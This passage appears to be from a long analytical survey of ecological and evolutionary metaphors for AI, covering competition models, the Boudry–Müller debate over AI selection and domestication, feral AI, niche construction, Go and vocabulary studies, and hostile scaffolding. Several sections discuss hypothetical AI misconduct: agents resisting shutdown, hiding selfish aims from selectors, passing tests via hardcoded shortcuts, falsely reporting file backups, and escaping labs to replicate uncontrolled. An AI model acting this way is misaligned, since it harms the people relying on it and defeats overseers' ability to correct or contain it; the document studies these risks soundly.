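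Control does not always have to be perfect. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching every person on Earth, because an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. But Boudry stresses that such successes are rare, as smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated after centuries of effort. The comparison suggests acting before copies of an AI become numerous and using several unrelated controls. If one copy in 1,000 can evade the first control and, independently, one in 1,000 can evade the second, only one in a million can evade both.

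Müller and colleagues nevertheless recommend absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would remove the danger, but it would be hard to achieve because people can already download some models and copy them on their own computers.

### Invaders and shared resources

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. TechRadar lists energy, computing power and data as shared resources. People could survive without computing power, and copying data doesn't use it up, so energy fits the argument best. A population can also greatly harm a rival without taking its resources. Müller and colleagues mention cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms.

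TechRadar compares AI to an invasive species in a headline, though the article names no expert who made the comparison. Ecologists use the term for a species that people bring to a new place, deliberately or by accident, and that then spreads and does damage there. A self-copying AI might also enter an environment with few defences against it. But invasive species usually arrive with abilities that evolved elsewhere. Boudry makes a similar objection to Müller and colleagues' warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of infecting animals. They reply that they meant that people knew the possible routes to a new disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly.

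An invader also has to increase while it is rare and the resident population is at its full size. If it can't, it dies out without displacing the resident. Ecologists can use a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s to calculate whether the invader will succeed and whether the resident will survive.

### How one population excludes another

The Lotka–Volterra model gives each population a capacity, *K*, which is the size at which it would stop growing if it were alone. An overlap coefficient, *a*, measures how much room one member of the other population takes up, compared with one of its own. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their growth rates when both are rare, then:

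growth of the first population = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁*N*₂) / *K*₁)

growth of the second population = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂*N*₁) / *K*₂)

Suppose both capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5, so that each member of one population takes up half a place in the other's capacity. A newcomer population facing 100 residents has 50 of its 100 places occupied, so it can grow. The two populations stop growing when each has about 67 members, because 67 plus half of 67 is about 100. The next table shows what happens if only the second capacity rises.

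| First capacity | Second capacity | First population settles at | Second population settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 150 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

With an overlap coefficient of 0.5, a second population with a capacity of 200 takes up all 100 of the first population's places. With a capacity of 300, it would take up 150 places, more than exist, so the first population can't recover even from a small number of survivors. The growth rates affect how long this takes but not the outcome.

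Competitive exclusion can happen even when two populations' needs only partly overlap, if one population becomes numerous enough. Having some needs that differ from AI's would therefore not guarantee our survival.

But the model assumes that each additional rival does the same damage, however many there already are, so it leaves out refuges such as the brackish water that protects Hutchinson's slower-breeding shrimp. If the rival could not use a particular half of the resources the first population lives on, the first population would fall no lower than 50.

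### What capacity and overlap could mean for AI

For people, capacity could mean the number that the available food, land and energy would support if there were no AI. For AI, it could mean the number of copies that the available chips and electricity could run, so new power stations and chip factories would raise AI's capacity. Overlap would then measure how many fewer people the food, land and energy could support for each additional AI copy. A data centre that takes over farmland would overlap more with people than one in a desert with its own solar panels.

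One copy of a chatbot is not equivalent to one person, but the choice of unit doesn't affect which population survives. If we count copies in thousands, the AI's capacity becomes 1,000 times smaller and each unit's effect on people 1,000 times larger. The outcome depends on the product of these two numbers, which gives the share of people's capacity that AI would take up at its full size. More efficient chips, for example, would reduce what each copy uses, but people would be no safer if the number of copies rose by the same factor.

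Other assumptions have no clear counterpart. In the model, a population grows whenever it has room. But people in rich countries tend to have fewer children than people in poor ones, so resources alone don't determine human numbers. AI systems don't multiply just because electricity is available, either. A company normally decides whether to run more copies. The model also treats the two populations purely as rivals, although AI systems currently need people to keep the power on. And it keeps capacity and overlap fixed, whereas governments can limit data centres and landowners can refuse to sell land for them.

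Even if all of these assumptions held, people could survive in the model without doing well. Ecologists would call the second row of the table coexistence, although the first population is only a third of the size it would be without its rival.

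## AI as a domesticated population

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs leave many more pups than others. Yet most breeds are gentle with people, because breeders choose gentle dogs and owners often put down the ones that bite. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks's claim that selection will make AI systems selfish. They agree that undirected selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but when someone directs it, the result depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for.

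Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think current AI systems do qualify, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, was not selected from competing, slightly different copies that GPT-4 had made of itself. Biologists still disagree about the definition. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, accept that their own definition largely removes the distinction between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. Boudry and Friederich need the narrower definition because their conclusion rests on human control.

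Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo selection by Lewontin's definition, which covers dog breeding, but then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks had noted that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree, but say the difference is decisive for which traits will spread.

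A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. The argument is only that selfishness won't appear by default while people do the selecting.

Competition might still push companies into breeding systems that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely too, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But an air crash is hard to miss, and the airline is easy to identify. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand it less well. They conclude that AI may be hard to make safe, but that this is no reason to expect it to become selfish.

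### More and less Darwinian processes

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that processes meeting Lewontin's conditions can be more or less Darwinian. One factor is how accurately offspring copy their parents, since copying must preserve useful traits but still allow new ones to appear. Another is whether small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness, which lets a population improve step by step. A third is whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck. Empires are a marginal case because some grow at the expense of others, but they don't have offspring.

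Boudry and Friederich apply this scale to AI and give the most weight to whether intelligent agents direct the process. The table compares three populations on the points most important to their argument.

| | Wild microbe | Dog breeding | Software market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where new variants come from | Undirected mutations | Undirected mutations and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them large |
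| Where traits come from | The parent cell, and often unrelated microbes | Two parents | Earlier versions and rivals' products |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival in the surroundings | The breeder | Customers, companies and regulators |

Overall, microbes are the most Darwinian of the three and the software market is the least. On inheritance, however, dogs are more Darwinian than microbes, which often take genes from unrelated neighbours. Boudry and Friederich say that selection weakens when lineages share their innovations freely, but the spread of antibiotic resistance suggests that populations that share this way can still be dangerous. Gentle dogs owe their temperament to who selected them (the last row of the table), so this matters more than a population's overall place on the scale.

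### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The dispute moved to PNAS in 2026, when Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI*, which criticised Boudry and Friederich's paper. Boudry answered in a commentary and, at greater length, on his blog. Müller and colleagues replied in July, and Boudry answered them again in *What Does AI Want?*

Their clearest disagreement about an existing system concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine. In this system, a language model varied the agents' code by rewriting it. The system then scored the agents on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. According to Boudry, the system's human designers chose both tests, and the scores largely determined which agents could have offspring.

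Müller and colleagues put more weight on the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement of its own coding, while Boudry puts more on the scoring. On the scale he and Friederich use, the machine is a breeding programme. The scoring counts for more on that scale, because a breeder can get gentle dogs from entirely random mutations.

However, designers can choose a test without controlling everything it rewards. Suppose one agent repairs a faulty program and another adds a line that gives the right answer only for the cases in the test, so both pass. If the shortcut is quicker to find, agents that take it could fill the archive. People would still control the agents' reproduction, but they would be breeding for a trait they didn't intend.

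### Breeders or an ecology?

Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), alter it and pass it on. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that most domestication worked this way. Medieval crops came from thousands of farmers making their own choices, often without much thought. He also expects people with different aims to shape AI systems in different ways, as dog breeders did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all the systems will become selfish.

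That reply works only for traits on which people's aims differ. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe. Early farmers gathered and resowed more of the grain that stayed on the stalk, so cultivated wheat came to keep its grain when ripe, whatever size or flavour each farmer preferred. Software users with very different aims might likewise all leave in place whatever is hard to remove. Darwin called this kind of selection "unconscious" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

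Müller and colleagues also expect selection for engagement or offensive ability to undo the docility that developers have bred for. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but denies that it would make the AI selfish. He compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for their own profit. Müller and colleagues also ask who controlled whom as people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry likens this to claiming that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs, when the breeder's taste is enough to explain the fluffy coat.

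The two descriptions lead to different expectations if a trait stops benefiting its maker. A tobacco company that no longer profited from nicotine would remove it. If an AI trait kept spreading against its developer's wishes, calling it "selfish" would begin to help explain why it spread. GPT-4o's return after users protested came close to this, but OpenAI chose to restore the model and later removed it anyway.

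### Does a cleverer population escape its breeder?

Müller and colleagues worry that selecting AI for cognitive ability will erode human control. Boudry disagrees, citing chess programs, which after decades of selection for better play are far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance or self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

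Chess programs are good evidence that skill doesn't produce ambition. They are less informative about control, because finding better chess moves doesn't help a program copy itself or persuade an engineer not to shut it down, while being able to write code and persuade people might. Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability in their July reply. For example, an assistant that can make payments without asking saves its owner more time than one that has to ask, but it can also lose more money.

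An agent might also resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing a task that people gave it. According to a comment on Boudry's essay, AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour, and this period is lengthening. Chess programs have no way to affect their own shutdown, so their behavior isn't evidence of whether such agents will resist.

Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that cattle still kick and struggle when in distress, because thousands of years of breeding have not erased the instincts of their wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of people who have such instincts and may reproduce some of the behaviour.

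### Judging by behaviour

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that judging complex AI systems only by their behaviour carries some risk. But he regards this as normal for domestication, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing genetics. He and Friederich had acknowledged the risk in their paper, with the example of potato breeders who sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene.

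Weeds are a more worrying precedent for AI than poisonous potatoes, which make someone ill soon after they reach the table. People weeding rice fields pull up barnyard grass when they can tell it from rice, and some populations of the weed now closely resemble rice. The weeders knew what they wanted, but they removed only the plants they could recognise. Developers have more control over AI models than weeders have over barnyard grass, which sows itself. Developers can also examine a model's parameters, though they still understand them poorly.

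Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system that understood its selectors' criteria might hide its selfish aims. They reply that such a system must already have selfish aims to hide, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. The weed's resemblance to rice doesn't raise this problem, because it required no aim, only some plants that happened to be harder to spot.

### Does deception need a stake?

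Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. The models learned from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth doesn't know that its markings are deceptive, but the genes for those markings spread because the deception works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

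This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that AI companies always respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If they do, deception that goes unnoticed has an advantage over deception that is caught. It would take more than this for AI to evolve into a liar. Boudry and Friederich point out that each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers responding effectively at any stage, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

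Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They add that the system might then gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited differences. They are right that harm doesn't require a stake. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a company's files, the company has no backup, whatever produced the report. A stake does matter to the prediction that deception will become better at surviving attempts to remove it. Boudry and Friederich set aside disasters from deception that didn't evolve as a separate problem, without ruling them out.

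### What selection acts on

Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler in support of his view: "In ML development, selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Drexler contrasts this with selection among whole systems that have to survive. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that work well. Drexler adds that an AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a single task and then stop, which leaves no lasting system to preserve itself.

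Drexler's point about selection on parts is reassuring only if the success of the parts doesn't depend on the survival of the whole. Genes are parts too, but an animal's genes usually reach the next generation only if it lives long enough to breed, so animals run from danger. A parameter in a chatbot, by contrast, keeps its value if that value improves the answers, whether or not the chatbot will be running tomorrow.

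The software around a model could create that dependence. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. If a company started every new agent with the memory of whichever old agent had run longest, habits that keep agents running would build up in the memory, even if the model's parameters never changed. To find out whether a system can "become a lineage", Rana and Singh want assessors to check whether an agent can start new copies, pass on material such as memories, vary that material, face selection and reach outside systems. They also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools.

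### If AI systems go feral

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced with inherited differences and without human control. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of competition under these conditions could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually anyway, through accident or malice, and will be very hard to eradicate.

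They differ on how close this is and how much evidence governments should need before acting. Müller and colleagues cite the self-copying tests and the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people, and blames it for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the Covid pandemic. Since both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, their disagreement matters most for work such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

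A feral AI population might keep some of the traits bred into it. A commenter on Boudry's blog observes that feral dogs, unlike wolves, are more likely to lick people than to bite them. The population's evolution also would not have to be blind, because capable agents might plan their own successors. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a reason to doubt a Darwinian disaster, but a population that plans its own improvement could be harder to contain than one that depends on chance mutations.

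### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry expects feral AI to cause a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have already led to such an arms race. Hackers release new viruses, some of which alter their own code, and defenders update their software long before a virus reaches every computer. Another comment on Boudry's blog calls this a natural experiment running since the 1980s, with billions of machines open to attack and no collapse of civilisation.

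The reassuring record on computer viruses involves little evolution. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they don't mutate. People write the viruses and other people write the defences, so the rough balance of recent decades has mainly been between programmers.

A capable agent could also do more than a virus after a setback. A typical virus that relies on one flaw is stuck once engineers repair that flaw, whereas an agent might look for another. If attackers find a serious flaw every 30 days and repairs take three days, computers are exposed for a tenth of the time. If an agent finds one every two days, at least one flaw is always open. An agent might also steal money to rent computers, or persuade somebody to help it.

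Some differences favour the defenders. A computer virus can fit into a small file, while a capable AI model needs a lot of memory and powerful chips, so there are fewer places where it can run undetected. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws faster.

Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that needs its host loses by killing it, but a feral AI might need electricity and chips without needing the particular people it harmed. Even in nature, a fungus that infects amphibians has wiped out many species, partly because it can survive on other species that tolerate it.

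Boudry himself mentions an exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction. He thinks feral AI would have a harder time because it would face domesticated AI instead of "large and dumb animals". His forecast therefore depends on the defenders' systems being able to compete with feral ones. Since a feral system descends from a domesticated one, an escape from a leading laboratory could leave defenders with no system more intelligent than the escaped one. They would then have to rely on having more computers and on their own AI systems staying obedient.

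## AI as part of the human environment

Some writers compare AI to an organism's environment, especially one that organisms have made, rather than to another organism such as a partner, parasite, rival or farm animal. *Hostile Scaffolding*, by the philosophers Timms and Spurrett, gives the beaver dam as an example of animals improving their own environment. The dam creates a pond and lengthens the water's edge, so the beavers can look for food over a wider area while staying close to safety.

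Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the selection acting on them or their descendants. Beavers build dams that create ponds, for example. Their young inherit the pond as well as their parents' genes, and good swimmers have a bigger advantage in a pond than in a shallow stream. Dawkins's "extended phenotype" also covers the dam, but emphasizes how the beavers' genes shape it. Niche construction also includes the dam's effect on later beavers.

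Dairying is the standard human example. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, soon after weaning. When people began keeping cattle, goats and sheep for milk, adults who still produced the enzyme could use a food that made others ill. Over thousands of years, genes for lifelong lactase production became common in several herding populations. Herders adapted sooner by learning to make cheese and yoghurt, which contain less of the sugar, and teaching their neighbours to do the same.

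Only cultural change of this sort can have happened in response to chatbots so far, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and nobody born since then has had children. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) lists several ways culture differs from genes. People can pick up a habit from anyone, they can copy it loosely, and they often choose or design what they pass on. A habit can therefore spread within months without helping anyone survive.

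The term "niche construction" is useful because it implies that a changed environment affects even people who never chose it, not just that people get used to new technology. Suppose most job applicants use a chatbot to polish their letters, and employers come to expect that polish. An applicant who refuses to use one now does worse than before, although nothing about the applicant has changed. Avoiding this effect would mean leaving the job market, which is much harder than leaving a partner.

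### Who builds the niche?

*Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* applies the idea to education. It describes people as building tools and practices for knowledge work that then reshape them. That is true of people in general, but the people who build an AI system are mostly not the ones who have to adjust to it.

The 2025 preprint *From "Tool" to "Niche Partner"* proposes the metaphors of AI as a "niche partner" or "environment engineer" that shapes how people think and live together. This view is meant to add to the two that ethicists tend to take, which treat AI either as a tool that should be fair and transparent or as an adversary that people may need to control. The preprint also claims that the interests of platform companies and states largely determine how AI changes the niche, and that the result often reproduces existing inequalities.

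This claim fits badly with the word "partner". If companies decide what an AI system is for, the companies correspond to the beavers and the system to the dam. Beavers live in the pond they make, so a bad dam harms its builders, but a company can profit from a system that makes other people's surroundings worse. The preprint's remedies include stronger antitrust enforcement, democratic control of data and publicly provided infrastructure, which suit this reading because they all target the owners.

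The preprint also suggests assessing the "health" of the whole system of people, AI and environment, using criteria such as diversity of thought, autonomy and fairness. It acknowledges that these would be immensely difficult to measure. Even with good measurements, someone would have to decide whose interests count, because the same change can help some and harm others, as a beaver pond helps beavers and frogs but drowns trees.

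### Machine culture

In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines help produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their argument that AI now affects all three parts of cultural evolution. AI systems produce new variants, such as strategies in games. Chatbots pass ideas on. Recommendation systems influence whom people learn from and what they see, and so which ideas last. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people's preferences shape the models too, which creates a feedback loop.

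The best-known new variant is the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's 2016 games against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. A surprising move changes a culture only if other players adopt it and keep using it.

### What happened to professional Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. Researchers like the game because professionals have recorded their matches for centuries and programs overtook the best humans at a known time.

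*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the study compared the human move's chance of winning with that of the program's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

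Before 2016, moves that departed from all previously recorded games scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09, perhaps because players could test new ideas against a program at home.

Quality also rose among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents whose last move had differed from it, so the players weren't simply memorising the program's moves. A weakness of the study is that it measures quality with KataGo, which belongs to the same family of programs that players train with. KataGo is much stronger than any human, so its ratings are a reasonable measure, but a player who has learned which moves it rates highly will score well even where those ratings are wrong.

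Better play in Go came with less variety, at least in the corners of the board. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, looking at the first eight moves in each corner, where players follow standard patterns built up over centuries. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of those played. After the first public release of a strong program in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37 percent. The new most popular pattern, which players had hardly ever used before, soon accounted for 18.7 percent.

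Choi and colleagues also calculated the chance that two patterns picked at random from the same year are identical, by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The best players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. They suggest this is because the programs' choices come without explanations, so it takes a strong player to learn from them.

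Growing similarity isn't necessarily a loss. If the new patterns are better, players who learn them will end up playing alike, as surgeons all came to wash their hands. Variety matters more if a discarded pattern would have led to something better, but counting patterns can't establish whether it would have.

The change looks smaller in a longer record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. Variety had reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. It had been much higher in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players, divided into many small groups. Beheim also notes that programs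 trained without human games rediscovered many human openings, so players had less to change than they feared.

Beheim and Choi can both be right, because players may vary where they place their first two stones and still play out each corner the same way. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) draws on Beheim's work to argue that anyone who attributes convergence to AI must separate the effect of the programs from that of the networks through which players share information. Choi and colleagues had no comparison group, but the internet had been spreading for years while the corner patterns stayed stable, so the programs better explain a sudden threefold rise in 2017.

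The newest results suggest that Go programs have influenced more than how professionals play openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) covers professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures how strongly control of one part of the board depends on the others. Since the programs arrived, this dependence has been higher in professional games, closer to its level in the programs' own games. It usually falls as human players improve, because beginners start many messy local fights, so the professionals have not simply moved further along the usual path from beginner to expert.

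Some popular evidence that Go players imitate AI is weaker than it sounds. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. That figure means little without knowing how often past players would have matched the same program. In Shin and colleagues' data, most of which comes from the decades before AlphaGo, about 40 percent of moves matched KataGo's choice, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the data includes only the first 60 moves of each game.

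### From chatbots into speech

Go players have a good reason to copy a program, since doing so helps them win. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports an experiment in which people passed on strategies that a machine had discovered. For such strategies to last, people must, among other things, be able to learn them, teach them and see that they work. Some words that chatbots use unusually often have also spread, though using them has no such obvious benefit.

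In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that language models favour. They first had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human texts and noted which words the models added most; "delve" ranked first. They then searched 824,634 episodes that appeared to be unscripted. Writers can paste in a chatbot's words without making them their own, but people talking freely have to produce the words themselves. The researchers have since extended the study to April 2026.

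The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had changed in a similar way before its release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more episodes than estimated, with a plausible range of 22 to 63 percent. The rise was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

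Use of "delve" then fell to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a mixed sample, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding "delve" after the press publicized it as a sign of AI writing. If people had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal instead of falling further. However, OpenAI's later models use "delve" less than people do, so they may also have reduced its use.

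An experiment with 496 people shows how people could pick up words from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment can't show whether the habit would last much beyond the three-minute delay.

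People pick up words from one another about as much as they do from chatbots, but chatbots reach more people. A word that a popular model uses often may reach hundreds of millions of people at once, while a teacher's favourite word may spread through a class. Companies then train new models on text from those people. This loop is what niche construction describes, in which people change their surroundings, adjust to them, and then change them again in ways that reflect how they have adjusted.

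None of this shows whether people who write with AI produce more similar work. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a caption-writing contest in which AI helped people produce more ideas with less effort. The funniest captions came mostly from people, but teams of people and AI took the top places. More ideas per person need not mean more ideas overall. If 100 people each go from five ideas to ten, but all have the same ten, the group has fewer ideas to choose from than when each person had five that no one else had.

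### Surroundings that work against the user

A niche can also harm the people who live in it. Timms and Spurrett use "scaffolding" for anything outside the head that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a calendar that makes it easier to find a free afternoon. They call scaffolding benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody gains.

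Their main example is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, players could watch the reels and estimate the odds fairly well. On modern ones, a random number generator determines the result, and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows ten symbols, one of them a jackpot. A player could reasonably guess that the chance of three jackpots is 1 in 1,000. But the machine may draw from 50 numbers for each reel and assign only one of them to the jackpot, which makes the real chance 1 in 125,000. Designers can also assign many of the losing numbers to the positions next to the jackpot, so that players often see near misses.

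Casino operators also track individual players. In 2005, the operator Harrah's planned a system to predict the "pain point" at which a gambler's losses would make them stop. An employee would bring the gambler a voucher just before that point. Gamblers disliked the interruption, so operators turned to subtler methods, such as credits that appear on the machine. The player has to decide whether to stop, and the operator profits if the player decides wrongly.

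The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that this kind of manipulation would be common. Anyone who falsified a subway map would mislead thousands of strangers and gain nothing from it, and passengers could compare it with other copies. Timms and Spurrett reply that casinos control the whole setting and can profit from everyone who enters. Smartphones make such control easier because people carry them everywhere and app companies can observe each user.

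In *Hostile Scaffolding*, a master's dissertation with the same title as the paper, Timms names AI as a subject for future research. The argument extends fairly easily to chatbots. Sterelny's passengers are safe partly because they all see the same map, whereas two people who ask a chatbot to recommend a hotel may get different answers and never find out. A chatbot funded by advertising might ask another interesting question whenever a user says goodbye. The user's task is to decide whether to stop, and the company gains from a longer conversation. If the company gained nothing from the extra time, these questions would be a nuisance but not hostile scaffolding.

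"Hostile scaffolding" covers much of what Brown and Brooks mean by calling phones parasites, without implying that a phone has interests. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* begins with the cigarette, which manufacturers refined in ways that made taking nicotine more harmful. Explaining this doesn't require treating the cigarette as an organism. "Hostile scaffolding" also requires critics to name the task, who is harmed and who benefits, which "parasite" can leave vague.

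Spiral personas are a harder case. If a persona harms its user and the company gains nothing, nobody benefits from the harm, so the definition doesn't apply. Lopez and Douglas would answer that the persona or its text benefits by spreading. Someone who thinks of AI only as part of the environment can't say that and has to treat the harm as an accident of training. "Accident" may be the better description if most of the cases came from GPT-4o itself and not from users copying one another.

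### Systems that act on their own

An AI agent can take many steps that nobody chose individually, unlike a beaver dam, which stays where it was built, or a slot machine, which does nothing until someone plays it. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut costs, and it cancels a contract that keeps a hospital supplied. Treating AI as part of the environment lets us ask who deployed the agent and how the hospital will cope, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do next. For that, we need to know what the agent is trying to achieve and what it can do.

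Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that large models are more like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press than like intelligent agents. The comparison fits a model that summarises a report on request, but it is weaker for one that plans and carries out a task over several hours. Bureaucracies do act, though, sometimes in ways that none of their members intended.

People and AI systems may also predict each other. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, observes that people have usually been better at predicting the animals, plants and tools they live with than those were at predicting them. A chatbot with years of someone's conversations might predict that person better than they can predict it. An agent that models its overseers might also change its behaviour in anticipation of what they will do, whereas a river does not respond to engineers' plans for a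 flood wall.

Ecologists could reply that an animal's environment has always included other animals, as in Elton's definition of the niche. A hawk, for example, is part of a thrasher's environment. But if the term includes things that pursue goals and respond to countermeasures, calling AI part of the environment no longer settles whether it is also a rival or a partner.

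## The view that ecological terms mislead

Some critics would drop the ecological vocabulary rather than decide whether AI is a partner, a parasite, a rival or a habitat. They object that it makes decisions look like natural events, confuses numbers with welfare, has a history of political abuse, and relies partly on concepts that ecologists dispute. Many of them were writing about related terms, such as "tech ecosystem" or "invasive species", so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to AI.

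### Decisions described as natural events

The sentence "The model colonised a new niche" leaves out the people involved. With them included, it might read: "In March, a company halved the price of its model. Managers at three hospital groups then bought it to write letters to patients, and dismissed 200 typists." From this version, a reader learns who made the decisions, when, and who lost their jobs. A patient who dislikes the letters knows where to complain, and a regulator can ask whether the hospitals tested the model first. The original sentence suggests that the model moved by itself into an empty space, although typists were already doing the work.

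Companies have often chosen such language themselves. In 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, described data on remote servers as being in a "cloud". Mother Jones' *How Nature Metaphors Shade Technology Companies From Scrutiny* (2023) points out that clouds are beyond human control, whereas servers belong to companies that governments can fine and regulate. Maria Farrell's *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022) objects that "ecosystem" implies competition and choice even where one company owns everything and sets the rules, as in an app store, and suggests "plantation" instead. Jiang's *(AI)sland Ecologies* (2023) makes a similar complaint about "AI ecosystems", in which start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and customers.

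Natural events also seem inevitable, and AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns against accepting the AI industry's present course as inevitable. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the phrase "autonomous agent" makes software, hardware and human labour look like a single actor. People then blame "AI" and overlook the organisations that built and deployed it.

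Two experiments tested whether people shift blame like this, though neither used ecological wording. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to some harm. About 36 percent assigned part of the fault to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

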